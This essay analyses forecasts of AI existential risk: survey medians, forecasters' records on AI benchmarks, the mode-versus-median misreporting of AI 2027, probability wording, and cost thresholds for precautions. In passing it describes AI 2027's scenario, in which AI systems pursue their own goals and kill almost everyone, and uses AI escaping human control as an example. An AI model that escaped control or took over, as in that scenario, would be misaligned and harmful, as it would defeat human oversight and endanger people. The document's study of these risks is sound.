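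A record of outcomes could settle the matter in principle, but it would have to be very long. Suppose someone claims that each event in a group has a 1 percent chance of happening, and we watch *n* of them, all independent, without any happening. By the usual convention in statistics, we can reject the claim if it gives this result less than a 5 percent chance. That chance is 0.99ⁿ, which first drops below 5 percent when *n* is 299, so rejecting the claim takes about 300 resolved questions without a single event.

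A claim of 10 percent takes 29 quiet questions, a claim of 0.1 percent takes about 3,000, and a claim of 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000. Showing that the true figure is below 1 in 1,000, which is negligible by the convention used here, takes thousands of quiet questions or an argument that makes counting unnecessary.

The questions also have to be independent, and questions about AI in the same few years are not. Three hundred forecasts that no AI system will do something dangerous in 2027 could all come true or all fail for the same reason.

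When someone gives events very low probabilities, one event that happens is stronger evidence about their calibration than a long period in which none do. If a person has given 0.1 percent to each of 30 independent events and one of them happens, their estimates implied only a 3 percent chance of seeing any. People who dismiss unlikely events can therefore go for years without learning that they are badly calibrated, until one of those events happens.

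### What other people have answered

Since nobody can score an extinction forecast, the best remaining check on a forecaster's number is what other people say after thinking about the same question. (Whether governments should act on such numbers is a separate matter.)

Much of the data comes from three projects. The Forecasting Research Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. According to Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the tournament's AI results with the institute, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts made forecasts and went through four stages of deliberation. AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed thousands of people who publish in machine learning. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), also run by the institute, has repeatedly questioned experts, superforecasters and members of the public since 2025.

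| Who answered | Event | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| Domain experts, 2022 tournament | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| AI researchers, AI Impacts survey of 2023 | AI causes extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, with no deadline | 5% |
| LEAP experts, 2026, if AI progress is slow | AI kills more than 10% of humanity by 2100 | 2% |
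| LEAP experts, 2026, if AI progress is rapid | AI kills more than 10% of humanity by 2100 | 10% |

None of these medians is negligible. The lowest is 380 times the 1 in 100,000 that someone who finds the scenario absurd would give it. The superforecasters did give a negligible median, one in a million, for extinction from AI by the nearer date of 2030, although their highest answer was 10 percent.

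The tournament is now a piece of history, since it ended a month before the release of ChatGPT. It was also supposed to produce a consensus. As Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* describes the plan, the experts would contribute their knowledge and the superforecasters their skill at prediction, and prize money would reward accuracy. The two groups should then have converged on good forecasts. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that after four months of discussion, with incentives to share their best arguments, neither side had materially moved the other. (A smaller project in 2023, built around people who disagreed about AI, ended much the same way.)

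Some of the gap may come from who took part. Forty-two percent of the experts had attended effective altruism meetups, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. Effective altruism is a movement that has long treated AI as one of the main threats to humanity's future. People who already worry about extinction are more likely to become experts on it and to join a tournament about it.

The 2023 AI Impacts survey put several versions of the extinction question to 2,778 participants. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that 1,321 of them answered the version in the table. Depending on the version, between 38 and 51 percent of researchers gave at least a 10 percent chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. The wording matters, but this difference of 13 percentage points is much smaller than the effect of switching the public to odds.

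In the same survey, many researchers held the kind of mixed view that listeners tend to oversimplify. Sixty-eight percent thought good outcomes from very advanced AI were more likely than bad ones, but 48 percent of those optimists still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 percent chance. So about a third of all respondents expected things to go well and also gave disaster a probability in the middling range or higher. Similarly, 59 percent of the pessimists gave an extremely good outcome at least a 5 percent chance.

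It's harder to tell how many people put the risk near zero. In the December 2024 survey that Hanania cites, the quarter who answered 1 percent or less could include both people who think the risk is 1 percent and people who think it's 1 in a billion, and most published summaries don't separate them. This is the most annoying gap in the data for anyone trying to tell unlikely scenarios from absurd ones.

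The two standard complaints about these surveys concern the low response rate and the questions. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that about 20,000 researchers were invited to the 2023 survey, which means about 14 percent took part, compared with 17 percent in 2022. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part after reading the questions. He told Scientific American that many were written from the perspective of an "AI-doomer", and answering some meant assuming that machines able to outperform humans at every task already exist.

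Dietterich has a point about the assumption, but the version in the table doesn't include it. The response rate is the bigger worry, because if the people who refused are mostly like Dietterich, the true median for the field is lower than 5 percent by an unknown amount.

Self-selection can have a large effect. The audience at a public event on AI risk at Harvard answered nearly the same question before the talks began, and their mean answer was 50.5 percent, compared with 16.2 percent for the AI researchers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes the difference partly to who chose to attend, but also to a slight change in wording, the use of ranges instead of free answers, and two years of progress in AI.

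Severin Field's survey of 111 experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, often comes up alongside these figures, but it didn't ask for probabilities. Field emailed 1,090 people, about 10 percent of whom replied, and asked how far they agreed with nine statements. Forty-two percent agreed that AGI is too far away to worry about, and 43 percent agreed that people generally overstate the catastrophic risks of AI. Yet 77 percent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. The last two shares add up to 120 percent, so at least a fifth of the experts must have agreed with both statements. That makes sense for someone who hears activists put the risk at 50 percent and believes it is 5 percent, but not for someone who believes it is 1 in 100,000.

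Field's introduction shows how a low probability can turn into none. It describes the AI researcher Yann LeCun as believing that the chance of catastrophe is "effectively zero", but the reference list labels the cited post "P(doom) < 1%". A probability just under 1 percent would be hundreds of times larger than what most people mean by zero, and the label alone doesn't show how far below 1 percent LeCun's estimate is.

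The latest figures, from the LEAP wave of May and June 2026, are for a catastrophe that kills more than 10 percent of humanity within five years, not for extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute asked people to assume either slow progress, in which AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, or rapid progress, in which it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical work. Under rapid progress, the median expert gave a 15 percent chance of such a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 and attributed about two-thirds of that risk to AI. Under slow progress, the median expert attributed about 30 percent of the risk to AI.

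To combine these conditional figures into one overall figure, we need the probability of rapid progress, and LEAP's early results caused some confusion about it. The institute had asked experts what share of the panel would say in 2030 that the rapid scenario best matched events. The average answer was 23 percent, which the institute's first report presented as a probability. As the discussion of *Introducing LEAP* records, critics objected that a forecast of how many people will say something isn't the probability that it's true, and the institute changed the wording. Without the probability of rapid progress, we can only say that a typical expert's overall figure for 2100 is probably between 2 and 10 percent.

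Some survey estimates are high because they include much smaller disasters. *Prioritizing risks from AI* describes a study in which 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had a more than 10 percent chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. The study's definition of "catastrophic" includes a financial loss of over $100 billion, which would be terrible but has little to do with losing control of the world to machines. A headline about experts and a "10 percent chance of AI catastrophe" could refer to either.

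*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports that users of Metaculus, a site that combines its members' forecasts, put the chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5 percent as of March 2026, with AI accounting for about 3 percentage points. The AI figure is the same as the experts' median in the 2022 tournament and about eight times the superforecasters'. Metaculus users choose which questions to answer, so they may also be a worried group.

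### How well these groups have forecast AI

Many people trust superforecasters because of their record, which includes forecasts about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of 172 questions from the 2022 tournament that had resolved by the time of its analysis. Superforecasters and domain experts both underestimated how fast AI would improve, and the superforecasters underestimated it more.

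| AI result | Superforecasters' probability | Domain experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score achieved on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score achieved on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score achieved on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

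The experts gave the gold medal 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did. The four questions are far from independent, since they all depend on how fast language models improve, so the results are closer to one surprise than to four. Multiplying the ratios for all four, which would favour the experts by a factor of about 65, would therefore overstate the experts' advantage.

Both groups of forecasters were too optimistic about some technologies. They expected cheaper green hydrogen and far more capture of carbon dioxide from the air than the world got. Over all the resolved questions, the superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate, and neither group beat a simple rule that extended current trends. A person's accuracy on these questions did not correlate meaningfully with their estimate of existential risk, so checking who was right about benchmarks does not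 yet help in deciding whom to believe about extinction.

The dates AI researchers give have also been unstable. In the 2022 AI Impacts survey, the combined forecast gave an even chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2060. A year later, that date had moved 13 years earlier, to 2047.

More recent forecasts have a mixed record. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares the median forecasts from a survey with actual results by the end of 2025. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the median forecast was 40 percent and the best result was 40.7 percent. On Cybench, a test of hacking skills, the forecast was 62 percent and the result was 82 percent. On OSWorld, a test of simple computer use, the forecast was 60 percent. Epoch AI judged that fairly close to the result of 66.3 percent, but later corrected the result to 72.6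 percent. Where the forecasters missed by a wide margin, they again expected too little progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* likewise finds that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert on its own panel is substantially underestimating progress.

Superforecasters may also have changed their minds. In 2022 they gave a 1 percent chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm the existence of AGI by 2030, while experts gave 9 percent. In 2026, LEAP asked when AGI would arrive, using a demanding definition and assuming that it arrives this century. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives a median of 2047 for superforecasters and 2050 for experts. The people and the questions are different, so this doesn't prove that anyone changed their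 mind, but superforecasters no longer seem to expect AGI later than experts do.

If the sceptics of 2022 underestimated the speed of AI progress, their estimates of extinction risk were probably too low as well. LEAP's experts gave a risk for 2100 that was five times higher if progress is rapid than if it is slow. Multiplying the superforecasters' 2022 estimate of 0.38 percent by five gives 1.9 percent. The calculation is crude, because the two panels answered questions about different events and the superforecasters hadn't assumed slow progress. Still, it suggests that a sceptic who accepts having underestimated the speed of AI progress can stay well below 10 percent without contradiction, but will find it harder to defend a figure below 1 in 1,000.

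## Reporting a scenario that is not your central forecast

When a forecaster reports a scenario with a 20 percent chance, readers may remember the scenario and forget the probability. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) had this problem on a large scale when almost a million people visited its website within weeks.

In the story, AI systems take over the work of AI research during 2027 and become far more capable than any person within about a year. It has two endings, and in the darker one the systems pursue their own goals and kill almost everyone in 2030. The authors warn in the foreword that much of this is guesswork, though they call it "strikingly plausible" that superintelligence could arrive by the end of the decade. They weren't confident that it would arrive in 2027, but many readers thought they were, partly because there are two common ways to summarize a forecast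 as a single year.

### The most likely year and the median year

Here is an invented forecast, made at the start of 2026, of when AI will first match the best human experts at nearly every mental task.

| Year | Chance that it happens then | Chance that it has happened by the end |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 5% | 5% |
| 2027 | 16% | 21% |
| 2028 | 13% | 34% |
| 2029 | 10% | 44% |
| 2030 | 8% | 52% |
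| 2031 to 2040 | 33% | 85% |
| After 2040, or never | 15% | 100% |

The mode is 2027, but this forecaster sees a 79 percent chance that the event comes later or never. The median is 2030, the first year in which the right-hand column passes 50 percent. The mode comes earlier because the event can't happen before now but could take decades, so the later possibilities are spread thinly over many years.

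Suppose a forecaster publishes a story set in 2027 and later mentions a median of 2030. A reporter could write that the forecast had slipped by three years, even though it hadn't changed.

### What the authors expected in April 2025

Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author and a former OpenAI researcher, had a median of 2027 for AGI when the team began writing. By publication his median was 2028, though his mode was still 2027. Eli Lifland's median was 2031. Scott Alexander, who rewrote the drafts to make them more engaging, gave no exact years in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, but put his own median and the others' later in the 2020s or in the early 2030s. Another author recalled that most of the team's modes were around 2027 or 2028.

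The probabilities they gave to 2027 are harder to determine. Kokotajlo's median implies that he gave AGI less than a 50 percent chance of arriving by the end of that year. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland thought Kokotajlo still gave it 20 percent after pushing his dates back, so Kokotajlo's figure at publication was presumably between 20 and 50 percent.

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), a supplement to the scenario, gives ranges for an earlier milestone, the "superhuman coder". This is an AI that can do any coding task that the best engineer at a leading AI company can, but much faster and more cheaply.

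| Forecaster | Median for a superhuman coder | 80 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Eli Lifland | 2030 | 2026 to after 2050 |
| Nikola Jurkovic | 2028 | 2026 to 2040 |
| Three forecasters from the firm FutureSearch | 2033 | 2027 to after 2050 |

An 80 percent range leaves a 10 percent chance on either side. Lifland therefore gave a chance of at least 10 percent but less than 50 percent that a superhuman coder would exist by the end of 2027. The forecasts assume no government or self-imposed slowdown and no large catastrophe, so an unconditional forecast would be somewhat later.

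Alexander said the team kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's mode, the single year he thought most likely, and because changing it would have been annoying. Lifland said that moving the story by even a year would have meant rewriting a nearly finished draft, and that the scenario was meant to represent Kokotajlo's view rather than an average. Alexander suggested reading it as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning there was about a four-in-five chance that things would go more slowly.

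### Choosing the likeliest next step

Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the scenario by repeatedly asking what would happen next. One reader objected that a story that always takes the most likely next step will tend to finish too early.

A writer can choose the most likely duration for every step of a scenario and still end up with a date well before the most likely one. Suppose a project has ten consecutive steps, each with a 70 percent chance of taking 3 months and a 30 percent chance of taking 12, independently of the others. Choosing the likelier duration every time gives a total of 30 months, but the chance that no step is delayed is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3 percent. The most likely number of delays is three, which makes the total 57 months.

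Lifland described a similar problem in the AXRP interview. He imagined a 3 percent chance each month of something "super crazy" happening. A writer who always chooses the likelier outcome for each month will never include such an event, even though there is an 84 percent chance of at least one over five years. He thought the team should perhaps have included more such events, but each would have given critics another improbable detail to mock.

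### What the newspapers reported

At the end of 2025 the authors' organisation, the AI Futures Project, released a new forecasting model. Several newspapers then reported that the authors had postponed the end of humanity. The organisation listed the mistakes it found in this coverage in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, posted in January 2026.

| Mistake | Publications, according to the AI Futures Project |
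|---|---|
| Implying that the authors had been confident of a milestone in 2027 | The Guardian, Inc, the Daily Mirror |
| Comparing the old mode with the new model's output on median settings | The Guardian, The Independent, The Washington Post, the Daily Mirror |
| Comparing the old mode with Kokotajlo's new median | The Washington Post |
| Presenting output based on Lifland's settings as Kokotajlo's view | The Guardian, The Independent, The Washington Post, the Daily Mirror |

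Kokotajlo's median for AGI did move later, from 2028 to December 2030, a change of about two and a half years if "2028" means the middle of that year. Measuring from his old mode, the middle of 2027, would exaggerate the change to three and a half years. Mistaking Lifland's median, which was by then January 2035, for Kokotajlo's would exaggerate it further.

Inc's headline said the expert had "Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027". Even if the scenario were a confident prediction, the correct year would be 2030, when the people in it die.

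The authors accept some of the blame, conceding that the comparison was "tricky" to get right because they hadn't reported their old medians or their new mode very prominently. They added a paragraph about their uncertainty to the scenario's foreword and changed the new model's website to show Kokotajlo's settings by default. The site had already labelled the previous default settings as Lifland's, but journalists associated the project with Kokotajlo. In the comments on *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, one of the authors says they wrote to every publication and got one reply, which denied that anything in the article was wrong.

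The complaint about implied confidence seems fair, since the authors had stated their uncertainty several times. The complaint about modes and medians is weaker, because to compare like with like, a reporter would have had to find the old median in a footnote, a supplement or a blog post, and know why it mattered.

In a later update, the AI Futures Project estimates that reality is moving at about 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's pace. At that rate, an event the scenario places two years after publication would come three to ten months late. The project also describes its new forecasts as conditional on AI going "as fast as is technically feasible", which is another qualification that a headline may omit.

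### Whether the title invited the error

One critic, whom the team had interviewed for advice early on, thought the authors would lose their credibility when 2027 arrived because they had called the scenario "AI 2027". Another doubted that most people can think sensibly about a 10 percent chance of disaster. He expected them to hear either "it won't happen" or "it's guaranteed", and by 2028 to have forgotten the scenario or be using its failure to come true to dismiss other warnings.

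Kokotajlo told the first critic that the team would probably have changed the title if the critic had objected before publication. In an internal survey, Kokotajlo's first choice had been "What 2027 Looks Like", followed by "Crunchtime 2027" and "What Superintelligence Looks Like". He now thinks that only the third would have been better, though its proposed web address, superintelligence2027.com, still included the year. Lifland told AXRP that the name contributed to people focusing on the date more than the team had anticipated, and that some were annoyed to learn the date wasn't the median.

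Lifland still defends the choice of year. He thinks it's fine to build a scenario around the mode if the mode falls between roughly the 15th and 85th percentiles of the forecast and the authors are open about it. The invented forecast above would qualify, because it gives a 21 percent chance of the event happening by the end of 2027. Others argued that a duller title would have reached fewer people, or that "AI 2029" would hold up no better if progress stalled.

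Lifland's defence works for the scenario but not for its title. Anyone who reads the footnotes can learn that 2027 is a mode, but most people who have heard of the scenario know only its name, and a bare year in a title looks like a prediction. A subtitle such as "a fast but plausible scenario" would have been easy to add. It might not have prevented the Inc headline, but it would have given the authors a much better case against it.

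### Toby Ord's case for a wide range

The philosopher Toby Ord argued in 2026 that forecasters should stop reducing their views on when AI will transform the world to a single year. Well-informed experts disagree so much about the date that nobody can reasonably be confident of a narrow range. Many of them also have wide ranges themselves, but listeners don't hear about these because the experts are known for a single number.

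Ord's main example is Kokotajlo's forecast, as of early 2026, of when AI would match top experts. The most likely year was 2028, but Kokotajlo gave only a 27 percent chance of it happening by then. The median was 2030, four years away. Ord thinks that almost everyone who hears "four years" will understand something like "between three and five", but Kokotajlo put 10 percent on less than one year and another 10 percent on more than 25.

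Some apparent disagreements disappear when people state whole ranges. One person warns that AI could transform the world within a few years, and another replies that 10 to 20 years is more likely. Ord's forecast, with a median of 2038 and an 80 percent range from 3 years to 100, is consistent with both claims.

Giving a range that wide is honest, but the range is hard to use in conversation. A reader told Ord that explaining a probability distribution to his friends would take an hour, and that even "between 2030 and 2040" struck them as pathetically vague. Ord suggested saying that leading forecasters can't rule it out before 2030 and think it will probably happen before 2040. Another reader proposed giving the 25th percentile, the median and the 75th percentile, because American universities publish the range spanned by the middle half of their students' test scores and families seem to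 manage with that. The first reader thought three numbers would confuse most people he knew even more.

Ord's wording is probably the best of these for a general audience. It gives two dates, and nobody could mistake either for the year the forecaster expects the event. But "can't rule out" describes a probability poorly, since it fits both 25 percent and 1 in 100,000. "About a one in four chance before 2030" would be clearer and no longer.

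### What probability words do to a reader

A reader of the January 2026 clarification recommended that the authors adopt a fixed vocabulary of "words of estimative probability". The phrase comes from a 1964 essay by Sherman Kent, who ran the CIA's office for national estimates. In 1951 his office had written that a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". When a State Department official asked what that meant, Kent said he had in mind odds of 65 to 35 in favour. The official was startled, because he had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent.

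Kent proposed a scale in which each phrase had a number.

| Kent's phrase | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93%, give or take about 6 points |
| Probable | 75%, give or take about 12 |
| Chances about even | 50%, give or take about 10 |
| Probably not | 30%, give or take about 10 |
| Almost certainly not | 7%, give or take about 5 |

A one-in-ten chance of AI escaping human control would be "almost certainly not" on Kent's scale. He could defend that label, since the event is nine times as likely not to happen, but most listeners would think they could ignore the subject. The scale has no phrase between that one and impossibility, so it has no suitable phrase for a chance of 1 in 100,000.

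The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments, has a similar scale. It uses "unlikely" for anything below 33 percent, "very unlikely" for anything below 10 percent and "exceptionally unlikely" for anything below 1 percent. An author who follows the scale can therefore call both a 9 percent risk and a 1 in 100,000 risk "very unlikely".

Readers don't follow the scale closely. In 2009, David Budescu and two other psychologists published an experiment in which 223 people read sentences from IPCC reports and estimated the probabilities the authors intended. Their estimates tended to be closer to 50 percent than the official definitions. Budescu and other colleagues found the same pattern in a 2014 study covering 24 countries and 17 languages. In both studies, putting the numerical range beside the phrase in the sentence brought readers closer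 to the intended meaning than putting a table of definitions elsewhere in the report.

Some phrases, such as "a small chance" or "some possibility", also direct a reader's attention to the event happening, while others, such as "unlikely" or "quite uncertain", direct it to the event not happening. The Norwegian psychologists Karl Halvor Teigen and Wibecke Brun showed this in the 1990s. People asked to continue a sentence that calls something possible tend to give reasons why it would happen, but if the sentence calls the same thing unlikely, they tend to give reasons why it wouldn't.

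In one experiment, people advised a friend with migraine on whether to try a new treatment. About nine in ten recommended it when told there was "some possibility" that it would help, but only about a third did when told it was "quite uncertain" that it would. People judge the two phrases to mean roughly the same probability, about 30 to 35 percent. When people saw that figure instead of a phrase, the share who recommended the treatment was in between.

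"There's a small chance that AI escapes human control" and "AI is unlikely to escape human control" can both describe a 10 percent probability, but readers of the first tend to imagine the escape, while readers of the second tend to think of reasons for calm. A writer can choose either wording, by taste or to suit a purpose, without saying anything false. Giving the number makes it harder to slant the forecast unnoticed, and stating the chances of both outcomes ("one chance in ten that it happens, nine in ten that it doesn't") helps a little more.

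### When the worst case became business as usual

Climate researchers made much the same mistake as the newspapers, but with a scenario from their own field. Around 2010, modellers produced four standard pathways for greenhouse gases over the 21st century, so that different teams could run their climate models on the same assumptions. The highest, RCP8.5, is named for the extra heating it implies by 2100, which is 8.5 watts per square metre. The modellers did not assign probabilities to the four pathways.

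RCP8.5 was meant to explore an unlikely, high-risk future. In a 2020 comment in *Nature*, the climate scientists Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters wrote that many studies, policymakers and journalists had come to call it "business as usual", as though it was what would happen without new climate policies. RCP8.5 leads to nearly 5°C of warming by 2100, compared with about 3°C under the policies in place when they wrote. Reaching RCP8.5 would generally require a fivefold increase in coal use, which would exceed some estimates of how much coal is recoverable.

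Hausfather and Peters wanted researchers to keep the pathway but label it as an unlikely worst case and put more plausible pathways beside it. Christopher Schwalm and two colleagues replied later that year that total carbon dioxide emissions from 2005 to 2020 had been within 1 percent of RCP8.5, and that the pathway remained useful for planning up to the middle of the century. The two positions are mostly compatible, because a pathway can match the recent past and still be a bad guess about 2100.

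The climate case shows that expertise doesn't prevent this error. RCP8.5 came without a probability, and the name "business as usual" wrongly implied to the researchers who used it that it was the expected outcome.

### A short reporting form

A forecaster can prevent most of these misunderstandings by answering five questions in large type next to the scenario. *AI 2027* could have included the following answers in April 2025, which are drawn from published material and later disclosures.

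| Question | Answer for *AI 2027* |
|---|---|
| How probable is it? | About 20 percent that AI progress is at least this fast |
| How wide is the range? | Lifland's 80 percent range for a superhuman coder is 2026 to after 2050 |
| Is it the mode? | 2027 is the most likely single year, or close to it, but earlier than every author's median |
| What do the authors expect instead? | Slower progress, with a median for AGI of 2028 (Kokotajlo) or 2031 (Lifland) |
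| Which details are illustration? | The fictional companies, the theft of an AI model by China, the exact goals the AI develops, the biological weapon |

The 20 percent comes from Alexander's description of an 80th percentile fast scenario. It covers the pace of events and not the ending, so it is not the authors' probability of extinction by 2030. The ending needs to be reported separately. Lifland told AXRP that the AI's particular goals in the story were perhaps 10 or 20 percent likely. He also put the chance that a misaligned AI would kill everyone at less than 50 percent, though many of the authors were close to 50 percent when they published.

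Few people will repeat a table, so the forecaster should also write a sentence to be quoted. *AI 2027* might have said, "We think there's about a one in five chance that AI moves this fast, and we expect it to take longer."

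## What a middling probability changes in a decision

Someone who thinks AI has a 10 percent chance of escaping human control and someone who thinks it has a 60 percent chance can agree about what to do, even though only the second expects it to happen. Whether they do depends largely on how much they would have to give up to take the proposed precaution.

### The decision threshold

Suppose a loss L has probability p, and a precaution costing C removes a share r of that probability. Without the precaution, the expected loss is p × L. With it, the expected loss falls to p × (1 − r) × L, but someone also has to pay C. The precaution is worth taking if

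C + p(1 − r)L < pL

Subtracting p(1 − r)L from both sides leaves C < prL, which means

p > C / (rL)

The decision threshold is the probability of a loss above which a precaution is worth its cost. If a precaution costs 1 unit and removes a fifth of the chance of losing 1,000 units, the threshold is 1 / (0.2 × 1,000), or 0.5 percent. If the same precaution costs 50 units, the threshold is 25 percent.

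| Probability of the loss | Expected loss avoided | If the precaution costs 1 | If the precaution costs 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.02 | Not worth it | Not worth it |
| 10% | 20 | Worth it | Not worth it |
| 60% | 120 | Worth it | Worth it |

People who put a scenario's probability at 10 or 60 percent would both take an easy precaution against it, while someone who puts it at 0.01 percent would not. If the precaution is demanding, only the person at 60 percent would take it. It therefore makes sense to ask which precaution is being considered before debating whether the probability is 10 or 60 percent.

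### What the formula leaves out

The share r is usually harder to estimate than p, and it can be negative, because some precautions make things worse. The formula treats the choice as all or nothing, but most precautions come in different sizes, and the first dollar usually does more good than the last. It also ignores the option of waiting for better evidence, which is available when a precaution would work just as well next year but not when it has to come before the danger is visible.

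A decision about a precaution has to use the chance of the loss if nobody takes that precaution. A reader of an essay on AI forecasts illustrated this with asteroids. The chance that one wipes us out may be close to zero partly because people would try to deflect it, so it would be silly to cite that low figure as a reason not to try. Similarly, someone who puts the chance of AI catastrophe at 1 percent because they expect companies and governments to be careful can't then use that figure to argue against being careful.

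The formula also weighs every unit of loss equally, and the result can change a lot if people don't. In slides for a talk, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) considers what risk of extinction people should accept in exchange for AI that raises economic growth to 10 percent a year. His answer is 33 percent under one standard assumption about how people value extra income, but 2 percent or less if extra income matters less to people who are already well off. If AI also halves death rates, the second figure rises to about 25 percent. C includes the loss of these benefits, which could make up most of C for a precaution such as stopping AI development.

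The formula also doesn't account for who bears the burden of a precaution, so a precaution can pass the test for society as a whole even when one group bears nearly all of it.

### Real money in place of invented units

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) also calculates what the United States should spend, starting from the roughly $10 million that American agencies use as the value of a life when they write safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000).

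The main case in one economic model assumes a 1 percent chance of extinction over about a decade. It assumes that spending can remove at most half of this risk, and that spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for the decade. If the risk is 0.5 percent, this falls to 8.3 percent.

The model also has a threshold. By Jones's approximation, spending anything is worthwhile only if the risk is above about a third of 1 percent. The approximation requires a product that rises in proportion to the risk to be greater than 1, and this product is 3 when the risk is 1 percent and 0.3 when it is 0.1 percent. In an interview with Gilson (2026), Jones said that nobody has to believe the probability is 90 percent before wanting to act, and that 1 percent is enough to justify economically large measures.

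These large amounts depend on a guess, because nobody has measured how much extinction risk a billion dollars of safety research removes. Jones therefore runs 10 million simulations with different values for the uncertain quantities. The best amount to spend averages 8.1 percent of GDP, but in a third of the simulations it is zero, because the risk is tiny or the spending does little.

### What journalists did with a small chance in February 2020

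On February 20, 2020, superforecasters gave a 3 percent chance that there would be at least 200,000 coronavirus cases a month later, and there were. The stock market had reached a record high eight days earlier and didn't plunge until mid-March. Scott Alexander concludes in *A Failure, But Not Of Prediction* (2020) that the scale of the pandemic was very hard to foresee, and he doesn't blame journalists for missing it.

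Alexander blames journalists for turning "probably not" into reassurance. A Vox tweet asked whether the coronavirus would be a deadly pandemic and answered "No." The Daily Beast said that flu was the real threat. Many journalists later said they had only passed on what experts told them, and Alexander asks how confident those experts had been. Wuhan was already under total lockdown, so he doubts anyone would have wanted to put the chance of a disaster elsewhere below 10 percent. At 10 percent, he thinks the headline should have been "TEN PERCENT CHANCE THAT THERE IS ABOUT TO BE A PANDEMIC", followed by warnings of a ruined economy, hundreds of thousands of deaths and months indoors.

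The 10 percent is Alexander's guess at what experts would have said, not a recorded forecast. But his headline would have been accurate even if the disaster had never happened, and it would have given readers a reason to prepare.

The journalist Tom Chivers made a similar criticism of his own work in UnHerd that April. In January he had headlined a piece "China's coronavirus will not be the next Black Death". This was true, but he had committed himself to almost nothing and given readers no advice about what to do. By contrast, Kelsey Piper wrote on February 6 that the virus probably wouldn't become a nightmare pandemic but still might, and urged people to stock up on food and supplies. Her advice was right even though her article was wrong when read as a prediction.

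Alexander found the same gap between belief and action in a survey he ran on a forum about probabilistic reasoning. Many of the forum's regulars had paid to have their brains frozen after death in case a future civilization could revive them. They gave this a 12 percent chance of working. A control group with no interest in the procedure gave it 15 percent. Alexander thinks the control group saw a number below 50 and concluded it wouldn't work, while the regulars thought a 12 percent chance was worth the price. The regulars may also have wanted eternal life more.

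Alexander thinks a 10 or 20 percent chance of catastrophe would have justified tough measures such as quarantine, but he doesn't do the calculation. Jones's figures allow a rough one. He puts the death rate from Covid-19 at about 0.3 percent, which at $10 million per life is a loss of $30,000 per person, counting only deaths. The formula also works if a precaution reduces the loss instead of its probability. If extra protective equipment costs $10 per person and prevents 5 percent of the deaths, the threshold is 10 / (0.05 × 30,000), or about 0.7 percent. If shutting down much of the economy costs 4 percent of GDP, about what the United States lost, and prevents half of the deaths, the cost is $3,400 per person and the threshold is about 23 percent.

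The shares of deaths prevented are invented, but with these numbers the superforecasters' 3 percent was already enough to justify buying the equipment in February, while Alexander's 10 percent wasn't enough to justify a full shutdown. A government could reasonably have bought masks at once and waited a little longer before closing schools.

### Are the estimates too unreliable to use?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments shouldn't put estimates of extinction risk into a calculation like this. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that a forecaster has only three ways to convince a sceptic, and that all three fail for extinction risk from AI.

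One way to estimate a probability is to count similar events. Insurers can do this for car accidents because there have been so many, but nothing in the past resembles losing control of a superintelligent AI. Another way is to use a well-tested theory. Astronomers have never seen an asteroid destroy a civilization, but they have recorded thousands of small impacts and can use those to estimate how often large ones occur. Nobody has a comparable model of technological progress and government.

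Narayanan and Kapoor say we can't tell from a forecaster's track record whether they exaggerate rare dangers. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a forecast below 1 percent. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100 percent, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the other forecaster is better using the log score, and about a trillion using the Brier score.

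Those totals are so large because the method compares average scores over all the questions, most of which have nothing to do with rare events. It would be much quicker to look only at the events that the second forecaster put at 1 percent. These would happen about half as often as claimed, and roughly 3,000 of them would be enough to notice the difference. Collecting that many would still take about 300,000 forecasts in all, and nobody has a record that long on questions about AI.

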